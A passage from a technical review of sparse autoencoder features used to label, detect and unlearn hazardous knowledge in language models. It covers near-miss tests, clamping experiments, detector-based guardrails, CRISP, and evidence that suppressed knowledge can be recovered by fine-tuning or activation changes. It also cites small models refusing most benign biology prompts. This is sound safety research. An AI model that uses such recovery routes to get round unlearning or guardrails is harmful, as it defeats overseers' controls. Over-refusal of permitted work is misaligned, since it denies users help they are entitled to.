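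To check whether the language model had simply written poor imitations, the researchers mixed 62 passages that had failed to activate their features with real examples and with passages written for other features. People rated them without knowing which was which. They judged 79% of the failed passages indistinguishable from the feature's examples, compared with 83% of the real ones. This is good evidence that most of the misses were due to the features rather than the quality of the passages.

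Sensitivity also falls as SAEs get wider. In Google's SAEs for the same layer, it averaged 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 with a million. At a given width, sensitivity was higher when more features were active per token. It also fell with width in smaller SAEs of seven designs, including Matryoshka SAEs. Feature absorption is one known cause of low sensitivity.

These averages are probably too optimistic for hazard features. Tian and colleagues excluded rare features by testing only those with at least 15 activating passages in two million tokens, or about one per 133,000 tokens. They also dropped features that often failed to fire on shortened versions of their own examples. These two filters left only 2,061 of the 10,000 features sampled from the million-feature SAE.

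A more basic limit is that sensitivity is measured against a feature's own examples, not against the human concept. A generator that imitated the examples for Claude 3 Sonnet's "developing biological weapons" feature would write more policy briefings and forum posts, so the feature could get a perfect score without being tested on a request for help making such weapons. Testing a hazard feature therefore requires texts written from the definition of the hazard as well as from the examples.

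### Trying to break the label with near misses

Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) point out in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* that automated labels tend to be too broad. Random text rarely exposes this because it has little in common with the examples that activate the feature, so they search for sentences that resemble those examples but don't activate it. A label that also fits these sentences is too broad and needs revising. The researchers also propose a more structured form of explanation, since one phrase often can't describe a feature that responds to several things.

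For a feature labelled "dangerous pathogens" or "biological hazard", a researcher could use texts like these:

| Near miss | Should a "dangerous pathogens" feature fire? | Should a "biological hazard" feature fire? |
|---|---|---|
| A vaccine trial against a dangerous virus | Yes | No |
| A computer virus in a hospital's network | No | No |
| A novel about a plague | Yes | No |
| A request for help causing an outbreak that never uses the word "virus" | Yes | Yes |

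The first three texts test for false alarms, and the last tests for a miss. A feature that fires on the hospital network text is probably responding to the word "virus". One that fires on the vaccine trial and the novel may fit the label "dangerous pathogens" but not "biological hazard".

Another way to test whether a feature depends on particular words is to insert them where they don't belong. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) did this for features that were supposed to represent reasoning, and also used a language model to help find counterexamples. Their theoretical analysis suggests that choosing features by comparing two sets of text can favour surface cues that happen to accompany the behaviour. Researchers choose most hazard features this way, so the concern probably applies to those features too. A simple test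 would be to add words like "biosafety" and "containment" to a cake recipe and see whether the feature activates.

### Safe-SAIL's 1,758 safety features

*Safe-SAIL* (Weng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is the largest effort to label features on sensitive subjects. It labelled 1,758 features of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, in the areas of pornography, politics, violence and terror. None of these areas concerns biology, chemistry or cyberattacks, but the method could be applied to them.

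Labelling every feature of every candidate SAE would have cost too much, so they first looked for a cheaper way to choose one. They had language models rewrite sensitive queries to remove one concept while changing as little else as possible, which gave 10,000 pairs of original and rewritten queries. For each feature, they calculated the share of pairs in which it fired on the original but not on the rewrite. They counted the features with a share above 0.25 and also averaged the share over all features in the dictionary, which gives the same information without a cutoff.

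They compared TopK SAEs at layer 17, most of them trained on the output of the MLP:

| SAE | Reconstruction error | Features with a share above 0.25 | Safety features found | Average label score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, *k* = 20 | 0.0346 | 130 | 366 | 0.367 |
| MLP, *k* = 200 | 0.0191 | 406 | 1,160 | 0.294 |
| MLP, *k* = 500 | 0.0125 | 215 | 775 | 0.308 |
| MLP, *k* = 1,000 | 0.0061 | 25 | 264 | 0.378 |
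| MLP, *k* = 2,000 | 0.0004 | 3 | 0 | None |
| Residual stream, *k* = 200 | 0.0858 | 120 | 505 | 0.341 |

The SAE with the best reconstruction had no usable safety features, so choosing by reconstruction error would have selected the worst one for this purpose. Weng and colleagues preferred the SAE with *k* = 200 on the MLP output, which had the most safety features and the most detailed ones, but the lowest average label score. The quick count predicted the number of safety features well, but the researchers found those features with the same kind of rewritten pairs, so some agreement was inevitable.

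Weng and colleagues counted a feature as a safety feature if at least 75% of the queries that activated it were originals rather than rewrites, and if it fired on more than 20% of the originals in a category. For example, a feature that fires on 24 of 100 originals and 6 of their rewrites passes, because 80% of the queries that activate it (24 of 30) are originals and it fires on 24% of the originals. They set the second threshold low because they expected each feature to cover only a small part of its category.

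The pairs are better matched than WMDP text and WikiText, but they still test for particular words as much as for danger. One original describes a mini-game in which terrorist organisations have seized a military camp. The rewrite replaces them with "enemy forces" and changes nothing else, so the game is still titled "Terror Attack". A feature for the word "terrorist" would pass this test, even though neither version is dangerous. In another pair, the rewrite removes a stabbing and a fatal shooting but keeps a hostage-taking, so the supposedly non-violent version is still violent.

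Weng and colleagues generated labels by giving a language model examples from several levels of activation. They compared three explainer models by simulation, in which a scorer predicts a feature's activations from its label. Predictions from DeepSeek-R1's labels had an average correlation of 0.325 with the real activations, compared with 0.286 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 0.186 for QwQ-32B's. To reduce the cost, they split each text into eight segments and had the scorer predict only whether the feature fired in each one. This cut the scorer's output by about 55%, and the results correlated at 0.8 with token-by-token scores. They also compared the methods with human predictions for 200 features.

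They treat a label as interpretable if its score is above 0.2. That is a low threshold, because even a correlation of 0.3 means the predictions account for only about 9% of the variation in activations. Such a label may be good enough for browsing a database, but using it in a monitor would require much stronger evidence.

A small case study shows how near misses can distinguish features with similar labels. Weng and colleagues asked the model what 20 pornographic websites were for and recorded how strongly three features labelled as responding to adult content fired. They repeated this with 20 invented websites with similar names and 20 ordinary ones. One feature was mostly inactive on the invented and ordinary sites, so they think it reflects what the model knows about a site, and that the other two respond to the form of the address. That feature still fired moderately on some invented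 sites, however, and all three hardly fired on one real site, OnlyFans, although the model confidently described it as adult content.

### What the weights can add

Examples show when a feature fires, but not which words its encoder looks for or which words its decoder promotes. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, read both from the weights, without running any text. Every token in a model's vocabulary has an embedding, the vector with which it enters the model, and an unembedding, a vector the model uses to score it as the next token. For feature *i* and token *t*, the two scores are

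$$\text{input}_{i,t} = \mathbf{w}^{enc}_i \cdot \mathbf{e}_t \qquad\qquad \text{output}_{i,t} = \mathrm{Norm}(\mathbf{d}_i)\cdot \mathbf{u}_t$$

where **e** is the embedding, **u** is the unembedding, and Norm is the rescaling that the model applies before scoring tokens. In a made-up case, a feature labelled "bioweapons" has encoder weights (0, 1), and the embeddings of "virus" and "committee" are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.8). The input scores are 0.1 for "virus" and 0.8 for "committee", which suggests that the feature responds to governance vocabulary. Its examples might not have revealed this, if every document about bioweapons in the corpus also mentioned a committee.

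Liu and Deng call a feature semantic if its ten highest-scoring tokens have similar spellings and similar embeddings, and if its influence is concentrated on a few tokens. One such feature in Gemma-2-9B promotes "freezer", "ice" and "chilled". Llama-3-70B-Instruct judged the token lists without knowing the classification and mostly agreed with it. Removing semantic features usually changed the top token's score more than removing comparable non-semantic ones. But a feature that promotes "ex", "Ex" and "exh", which is about spelling, also meets the criterion, so a list of similar tokens doesn't show that a feature represents a concept.

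Only about a quarter of the features in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B had output scores high enough to pass. The share was highest in the early and late layers and lowest in the middle layers, where researchers usually look for abstract features such as hazard. Liu and Deng found that many features affect attention, which moves information between tokens, and these effects needn't correspond to any word. A clear list of tokens can therefore show that a hazard label is wrong, but the lack of a clear list is little evidence for or against the label.

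*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adds a feature's decoder direction to a language model's activations and fine-tunes the later layers to describe the feature in words. The trained model can describe features it wasn't trained on, including some from other SAEs. Because it works from a feature's weights, this method could be useful when the examples are too sensitive to show to anyone, but its descriptions need the same tests as any other label.

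### Who can judge a hazard label?

Each of these tests depends on a person or a model judging whether a text fits the label. This is fairly easy for insults or pornography, and Weng and colleagues could use contractors for their human annotation. Judging whether a passage on virology would help an attacker is much harder, and few people are qualified to do it.

Language models are cheaper, but they may be least reliable on this kind of text. Weng and colleagues warn that the quality of their labels depends on the explainer and may vary across technical fields. An explainer that can't tell a routine laboratory method from a dangerous one will probably label both "biology" or both "bioweapons". It may also refuse to write a label, judging by how such models respond to ordinary prompts. In DeLeeuw's tests, Qwen 2.5 1.5B refused 83% of benign biology prompts and Phi-3-mini refused 87%. Larger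 explainers may refuse less often. It is worth counting the refusals, because dropping those features would remove the ones most likely to matter.

Leaving out difficult texts creates a similar problem. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* describes a score that excludes ambiguous texts, after a language model has rated whether each text expresses the concept clearly, partly or not at all. For a hazard label, many of the excluded texts would be dual-use, where a mistake by the feature matters most.

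If experts do the judging, at least two should rate the same texts independently. The percentage of texts they agree on can be misleading when hazards are rare. Suppose two experts each mark 10 of 100 texts as hazardous, and both mark 5 of the same texts. They agree on 90 texts overall, but two people marking 10 texts each at random would agree on about 82. Cohen's kappa corrects for this: (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. If experts agree only this well on what counts as hazardous, nobody can show that a feature detects it accurately.

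The texts may be unsafe to share. Weng and colleagues published their labels but not their SAE training data, and DeLeeuw restricts access to the hazard-adjacent prompts. Generating new text is riskier, because a faithful test of a "bioweapons" label would have a language model write the material the label describes. It would be safer for an organisation that already holds such text to run the SAE on it privately and publish only the counts, along with harmless near misses that anyone can check.

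## Does the model use the feature?

A feature can fire on hazardous text and have an accurate label without affecting the model's answers. Recognising a subject takes much less knowledge than answering questions about it, so a "pathogen" feature may fire on a question about how a particular virus spreads even if the model can't answer it. To test whether a feature affects the answers, researchers clamp it, holding its activation at a chosen value while the model runs, and check whether the answers change.

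### What clamping adds to the residual stream

An SAE's reconstruction usually misses part of the model's activation, and this part is called the error. Clamping feature *i* to a value *a* changes only that feature's contribution and leaves everything else alone, including the error. The new activation is therefore

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + (a - f_i)\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

In the made-up two-dimensional SAE, "virology" has the direction (1, 0) and fires at 3 on a token with the activation (3, 2). Clamping "virology" to zero gives (3, 2) + (0 − 3) × (1, 0) = (0, 2), which removes the virology and keeps the news style. Clamping it to −20 gives (−20, 2). No text could give "virology" a value of −20, because ReLU keeps feature values at or above zero. "Cooking", which has the direction (−1, 0), would fire at 20 on the new activation, far more strongly than on any recipe.

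If clamping the feature to zero changes the answer, the model was relying on the feature. If only clamping it to a large negative value changes the answer, the feature's direction can influence the answer, but the model may not have been relying on it.

### One feature and one question

In 2024, Farrell and colleagues used clamping to try to remove biology knowledge from two small Gemma models. They tested each model only on the WMDP questions it answered correctly in all 24 option orders. For gemma-2b-it, this left 172 of 1,273 biology questions. For gemma-2-2b-it, the paper lists 1,522 of 1,273, an obvious misprint. Muhamed and colleagues applied the same filter to that model and counted 522.

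A model guessing at random would pass this filter on a given question about once in 280 trillion tries, but a model can pass easily by using cues in the options. On 39 of the 172 questions, gemma-2b-it chose the correct option in every order even when the researchers left out the question text. Options like "All of the above" are usually correct in WMDP, and the model tends to pick them. If clamping makes the model answer those 39 questions incorrectly, it hasn't necessarily removed any knowledge of biology.

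Their main example is the natural-selection feature mentioned earlier, number 9163 in an SAE at layer 9 of 18 in gemma-2b-it. They tested it on a question about why captive bats carry less antibiotic resistance than bats that live near people. The feature fires mainly on option A, which is the correct answer but also the only option that mentions selective pressure. It could therefore fire there even in a model that didn't know which option was right.

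| Value of feature 9163 | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | None: A keeps a probability above 0.99 |
| Down to −5 | Very little |
| −10 to −15 | A becomes less likely and C more likely |
| About −18 to −20 | C has a probability above 0.99 |
| Below −20 | No further change, but more harm to the prediction of ordinary text |

The most informative result is that the model gave the same answer with the feature set to zero, which means it was getting the information some other way. Other features or the SAE's error term may have carried it, or earlier layers may already have copied it to other tokens. Because of shrinkage, setting the feature to zero could leave part of its direction in place, but then setting it to −5 should have made more difference.

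With the feature clamped at −20, the model was as confident in C as it had been in A, which doesn't look much like forgetting. When the researchers reordered the options, the clamped model was wrong in 19 of the 24 orders, compared with about 18 for guessing. For other features and questions, the number of wrong orders ranged from 2 to 24. Farrell and colleagues say it isn't clear whether clamping destroys the old information or swaps in new information.

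The effect was fairly specific. Clamping feature 9163 to values as low as −30 didn't harm gemma-2b-it's answers on unrelated subjects. The researchers also clamped randomly chosen features that fired on the bat question. Some had no effect, and others changed the answer but did a lot of damage elsewhere. Only biology features changed the answer with little damage. These results support the effect claim for feature 9163, though at a setting it never reaches by itself. They don't support the hazard claim, because natural selection isn't a hazard.

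### More features, and a comparison with fine-tuning

In gemma-2-2b-it, Farrell and colleagues used a public SAE at layer 3 and clamped the 10, 20 or 50 features that ranked highest under their selection rule. Clamping 10 features harmed the model's prediction of ordinary text less than clamping 20 or 50.

They compared clamping with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), a fine-tuning method that came out together with WMDP. RMU changes the model's weights to reduce a loss with two terms:

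$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x}_{forget} - s\,\mathbf{u} \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert \mathbf{x}_{retain} - \mathbf{x}^{0}_{retain} \rVert^2$$

Here **u** is a fixed random direction, *s* is a large number, and **x**⁰ is the original model's activation on the same text. The first term pushes activations on the forget corpus towards the random direction, which leaves the later layers little usable information. The second term keeps activations on harmless text (WikiText) close to the original model's.

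Both methods could lower the WMDP score to similar levels. Clamping did more damage to answers on unrelated subjects, such as history and geography, but less to the prediction of ordinary web text. Farrell and colleagues concluded that either SAEs or the way of intervening would need a large change before clamping could compete.

RMU's lower scores aren't clear evidence of forgetting either. After RMU, gemma-2b-it chose option A on 62% of questions, up from 25%, so part of the drop may come from a change in how the model picks answers rather than from lost knowledge. Farrell and colleagues also cite Arditi and Chughtai, who in 2024 recovered a significant fraction of the knowledge from an RMU model with a simple change to its activations. Arditi and Chughtai suggested that RMU works partly by detecting harmful prompts and then adding a large vector that overwrites the rest of the residual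 stream.

### Swapping in random directions

Clamping might work in the same way. The encoder determines where the change happens, and the decoder direction determines which way the activation moves. Farrell and colleagues separated these two roles. Whenever one of the original features fired, they clamped a randomly chosen feature to a large negative value instead.

In gemma-2-2b-it, the random directions lowered the WMDP score much less than the real ones did and harmed the prediction of ordinary text more. In gemma-2b-it, the random directions worked about as well as the real ones.

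The result in gemma-2b-it suggests that the score fell because a large disturbance affected the model whenever it processed biology, and that any other large disturbance would have lowered the score too. On this evidence, the features can detect a subject, but there is no reason to think their directions hold knowledge about it.

The gemma-2-2b-it result is more favourable because it implies that the features' own directions affect how the model answers. But they could do so without encoding the knowledge itself. If a direction represented "this is biology", pushing hard against it might make the model treat a virology question as a question about something else. The model would then answer incorrectly even though it still had its knowledge of virology.

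It would be a mistake to put the difference down to the models alone. The tests used different SAEs at different layers (3 and 9), and the researchers had selected the features differently. For gemma-2b-it, they used attribution, which estimates how much a feature contributes to the model's preference for the correct option:

$$\text{attribution}_i = f_i\,(\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \nabla_{\mathbf{x}}\, m)$$

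where *m* is the score of the correct option minus the average score of the wrong ones, and the gradient ∇ describes how *m* responds to small changes in the activation. If a feature fires at 3 and each unit along its direction adds 0.5 to *m*, its attribution is 1.5. The researchers checked the highest-scoring features by clamping them to −20, and dropped those that harmed unrelated answers. So the random directions did as well as features that the researchers had picked for their effect on these very answers.

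### Clamping only when the text looks hazardous

Farrell and colleagues' clamp acts on any token where a chosen feature fires, even if the text is harmless. Later methods clamp only when an added condition is met. In March 2025, Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues tested two such methods on the base model Gemma 2 2B in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*. They chose features by comparing WMDP's biology forget corpus with its biology retain corpus, which matches the forget corpus better than WikiText does.

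One version, Clamp Prime, acts only when a feature exceeds a small positive threshold. The other version, Refusal Clamp, uses ten biology features only as a trigger. If any of them rises above 0.05, it sets a different feature, which Neuronpedia labels as related to refusal, to −500.

| Method | WMDP biology | Harmless questions |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 58.6% | 57.1% |
| RMU | 31.5% | 58.3% |
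| Clamp Prime | 29.9% | 55.2% |
| Refusal Clamp | 27.2% | 53.5% |

Refusal Clamp brought the WMDP score closest to the 25% expected from guessing, but it is the hardest of the three methods to describe as removing knowledge. It leaves the biology features alone and pushes the refusal feature down, which should make the model more willing to answer if it has any coherent effect. More likely, a push that large just disrupts the model. When Khoriaty and colleagues ran an automated search for a suffix that would draw out one of the answers, both the Refusal Clamp and RMU models produced only gibberish. The researchers count this as a sign of robustness, but the gibberish doesn't show whether the models have lost their knowledge of biology or still have it.

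In April 2025, Muhamed and colleagues introduced dynamic SAE guardrails, which make the decision for the whole text. If an unusually large share of its tokens activates the chosen features, the method clamps all of those features to −500 at every token. Otherwise it changes nothing. They tested it on Gemma 2 2B-IT with 522 biology questions and 275 cybersecurity questions, all of which the unmodified model answered correctly in every order:

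| Method | Biology questions still correct | Cybersecurity questions still correct |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50.0% | 88.0% |
| Farrell and colleagues' clamping | 59.2% | 52.7% |
| Dynamic SAE guardrails | 29.6% | 26.7% |

For each method, Muhamed and colleagues reported the setting with the lowest WMDP score that kept at least 99% of the model's accuracy on harmless questions. RMU does poorly under that rule, particularly on cybersecurity, and they think this is because the cybersecurity forget corpus is small. The condition on clamping clearly helps, since without it, clamps stronger than −100 also lowered the scores on harmless questions.

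But those harmless questions leave out the field the hazard belongs to. The biology test used the four unrelated subjects mentioned earlier, including computer science. The cybersecurity test used biology in place of computer science, which left out the subject that a cybersecurity guardrail was most likely to damage. A guardrail that disabled the model on everything to do with computers could have done just as well on this test.

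The effect of clamping a feature to −500 is also weak evidence of whether the model normally uses the feature. Muhamed and colleagues analyse a simplified model in which the output moves in proportion to the feature. If the feature's activation is *f*, the effect of setting it to zero is proportional to *f*², and the effect of clamping it to −*c* is proportional to (*f* + *c*)². For a feature firing at 5, clamping to −500 therefore has (505/5)², or about 10,000, times the effect of setting it to zero, and almost all of that effect comes from the size of the clamp.

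### A perfect score from detection alone

*Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (Li, Duan and colleagues, September 2026) introduces ARIA, a method that keeps the detector but does not clamp features. ARIA trains a linear classifier on SAE features to recognise when a model is answering a question from the forget set. The classifier's inputs are, for each feature, the share of tokens on which the feature fires, its highest activation, and its highest activation in the first 64 tokens. If the classifier's score passes a threshold, ARIA replaces the answer with "I don't know."

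On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, accuracy fell from 32.8% to 0% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and from 32.2% to 0% for Gemma-3-1B-it. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic subjects, the two models lost 0.5 and 1.4 percentage points respectively. Fine-tuning the models afterwards, rewording the questions and sampling each answer 64 times recovered at most 0.25% of the answers.

A model that had lost the knowledge would still get about a quarter of the questions right by guessing, so a score of zero suggests that it isn't answering. Both models also had little knowledge to lose, since they started only seven or eight points above chance. Because ARIA's weights never change, its result shows that a detector can produce a perfect "forgetting" score without removing any knowledge. This is not a criticism of ARIA as a safeguard, since it is meant to control access.

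Even as a detector, it responded to more than cybersecurity content. Li and colleagues traced some of its false alarms on harmless questions to a feature that fires on confident openings such as "The correct answer is". Answers in the forget training set often begin that way.

### Making the change permanent

Anyone who has a model's weights can simply leave out the clamp, so none of these methods protects a model that a company releases openly. Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *CRISP*, use SAE features to guide a permanent change. They first pick the features that fire much more often, and more strongly, on the forget corpus than on the retain corpus. Then they fine-tune the model with three losses:

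$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{unlearn} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{retain} + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{coherence}$$

The unlearning loss falls as the chosen features fire less on the forget corpus. The retention loss keeps activations on the retain corpus close to the original model's. The coherence loss does the same for a few sentences written about the subject, so the model can still discuss it fluently. The finished model runs without an SAE.

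Ashuach and colleagues tested harmless knowledge with high-school and college biology questions, a much harder test than history or geography. They also had Claude Sonnet 4 rate the model's free-form writing on the subject for fluency, from 0 to 2. These are their biology results:

| Model and method | WMDP biology | Harmless biology | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, unchanged | 68.3% | 76.8% | 1.24 |
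| Llama-3.1-8B, RMU | 34.5% | 67.8% | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CRISP | 30.9% | 74.1% | 0.77 |
| Gemma-2-2B, unchanged | 55.3% | 55.3% | 1.07 |
| Gemma-2-2B, RMU | 27.8% | 48.8% | 0.76 |
| Gemma-2-2B, CRISP | 29.7% | 54.5% | 0.92 |

This is the best evidence so far that an intervention based on SAE features can lower a hazard score without also removing the model's other knowledge of the subject. The gains were smaller on cybersecurity, where Gemma-2-2B's score fell from 33.9%, not far above guessing, to 27.3%. The unchanged Gemma did better on the paper's overall score, which combines forgetting with retaining what the model should keep (52.6 against 49.0).

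The features still look like subject features. Ashuach and colleagues describe them as covering viral pathogens, disease transmission and biological threats. Two had misleading labels. The feature labelled as being about flowers also fired on text about viral replication, and the one labelled as being about financial crises also fired on text about poisoning and terrorism. Knowledge of harmless biology probably survived because the fine-tuning trains the model to suppress these features on the forget corpus and leave its activations unchanged on the other corpus. A model could do both by learning to recognise the forget corpus, as Arditi and Chughtai suspected happens with RMU. Ashuach and colleagues acknowledge that information may remain elsewhere in the model, and leave resistance to deliberate extraction for future work.

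Like CRISP, PISCES (Gur-Arieh et al., 2025) changes the model permanently. It uses an SAE to break down the weights of the model's MLP layers, then edits the parts that match features a person has picked.

### Controls for a causal claim

To show that a model uses a hazard feature, a researcher needs to compare clamping it with clamping random features at equal strength. The strength is the absolute difference between the feature's clamped and original activations, multiplied by the length of its decoder direction, and it should be matched at the same tokens. The comparison needs many random sets, because some random features damage the model's performance a lot and others don't damage it at all. Suppose clamping the hazard features lowers accuracy to 40%, and only 3 of 200 random sets lower it that far. By the same calculation as for shuffled labels, the *p*-value is (3 + 1) / (200 + 1),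 or about 0.02. The researcher should also report the result of clamping the hazard features to zero, which only removes their contribution.

The harmless questions must come from the same subject as the hazardous ones. If clamping lowers WMDP biology from 60% to 30% and ordinary virology from 70% to 35%, the feature covers virology in general, whatever its label. Muhamed and colleagues ran a similar test on non-hazardous text. They fine-tuned Gemma on BBC news articles, then tried to suppress its knowledge of some articles while keeping its knowledge of others from the same source. The knowledge score fell by 98.5% for the suppressed articles and by 4.2% for the rest. So their guardrail can separate very similar texts, at least when the model has recently been trained on them. This doesn't show that it would separate a dangerous virology question from a harmless one, but that would be easy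 to check with harmless questions about the same pathogens.

Multiple-choice scores need to be checked against free-form answers, because a model can do badly on multiple-choice questions and still retain the facts, as RMU's tendency to choose option A suggests. The fluency ratings for CRISP are only a partial check. They measure whether the model can still write about infection or genetics, but a fluent answer could still contain the hazardous fact. Someone qualified has to read the answers to look for it, and for biology they would have to do so privately.

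Finally, the researcher has to check that the knowledge is gone and not just hidden. Clamping and ARIA fail this check because they don't change the weights. For methods that do, researchers usually fine-tune the model a little and see whether the knowledge comes back. Muhamed and colleagues fine-tuned an RMU model on WMDP's biology questions for ten epochs. Its score rose quickly and ended above that of an ordinary model with the same extra training. When they switched on their guardrail during testing, the RMU model's score stayed near 25% throughout.

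Neither result shows whether RMU removed any knowledge. The researchers trained and tested the model on the same questions, so it may have learned the answers afresh. With the guardrail on, the low score shows only that the guardrail still worked. A better test would be to train the model on some questions and test it on others that depend on different facts. The same should be done with a comparison model that never learned the material, such as one trained on filtered data. If the treated model recovers facts it wasn't retrained on and the comparison model doesn't, the knowledge was still in the treated model after RMU.

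A clamping result that passes these checks still applies to only one SAE. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs with different designs, sparsity settings and amounts of training data, and found that unlearning was the most sensitive to configuration of their tests, though they could run it only on Gemma. If clamping doesn't change the model's answers, the reason may therefore lie in the SAE as much as in the model. A successful result needs to be repeated on an SAE with different settings.
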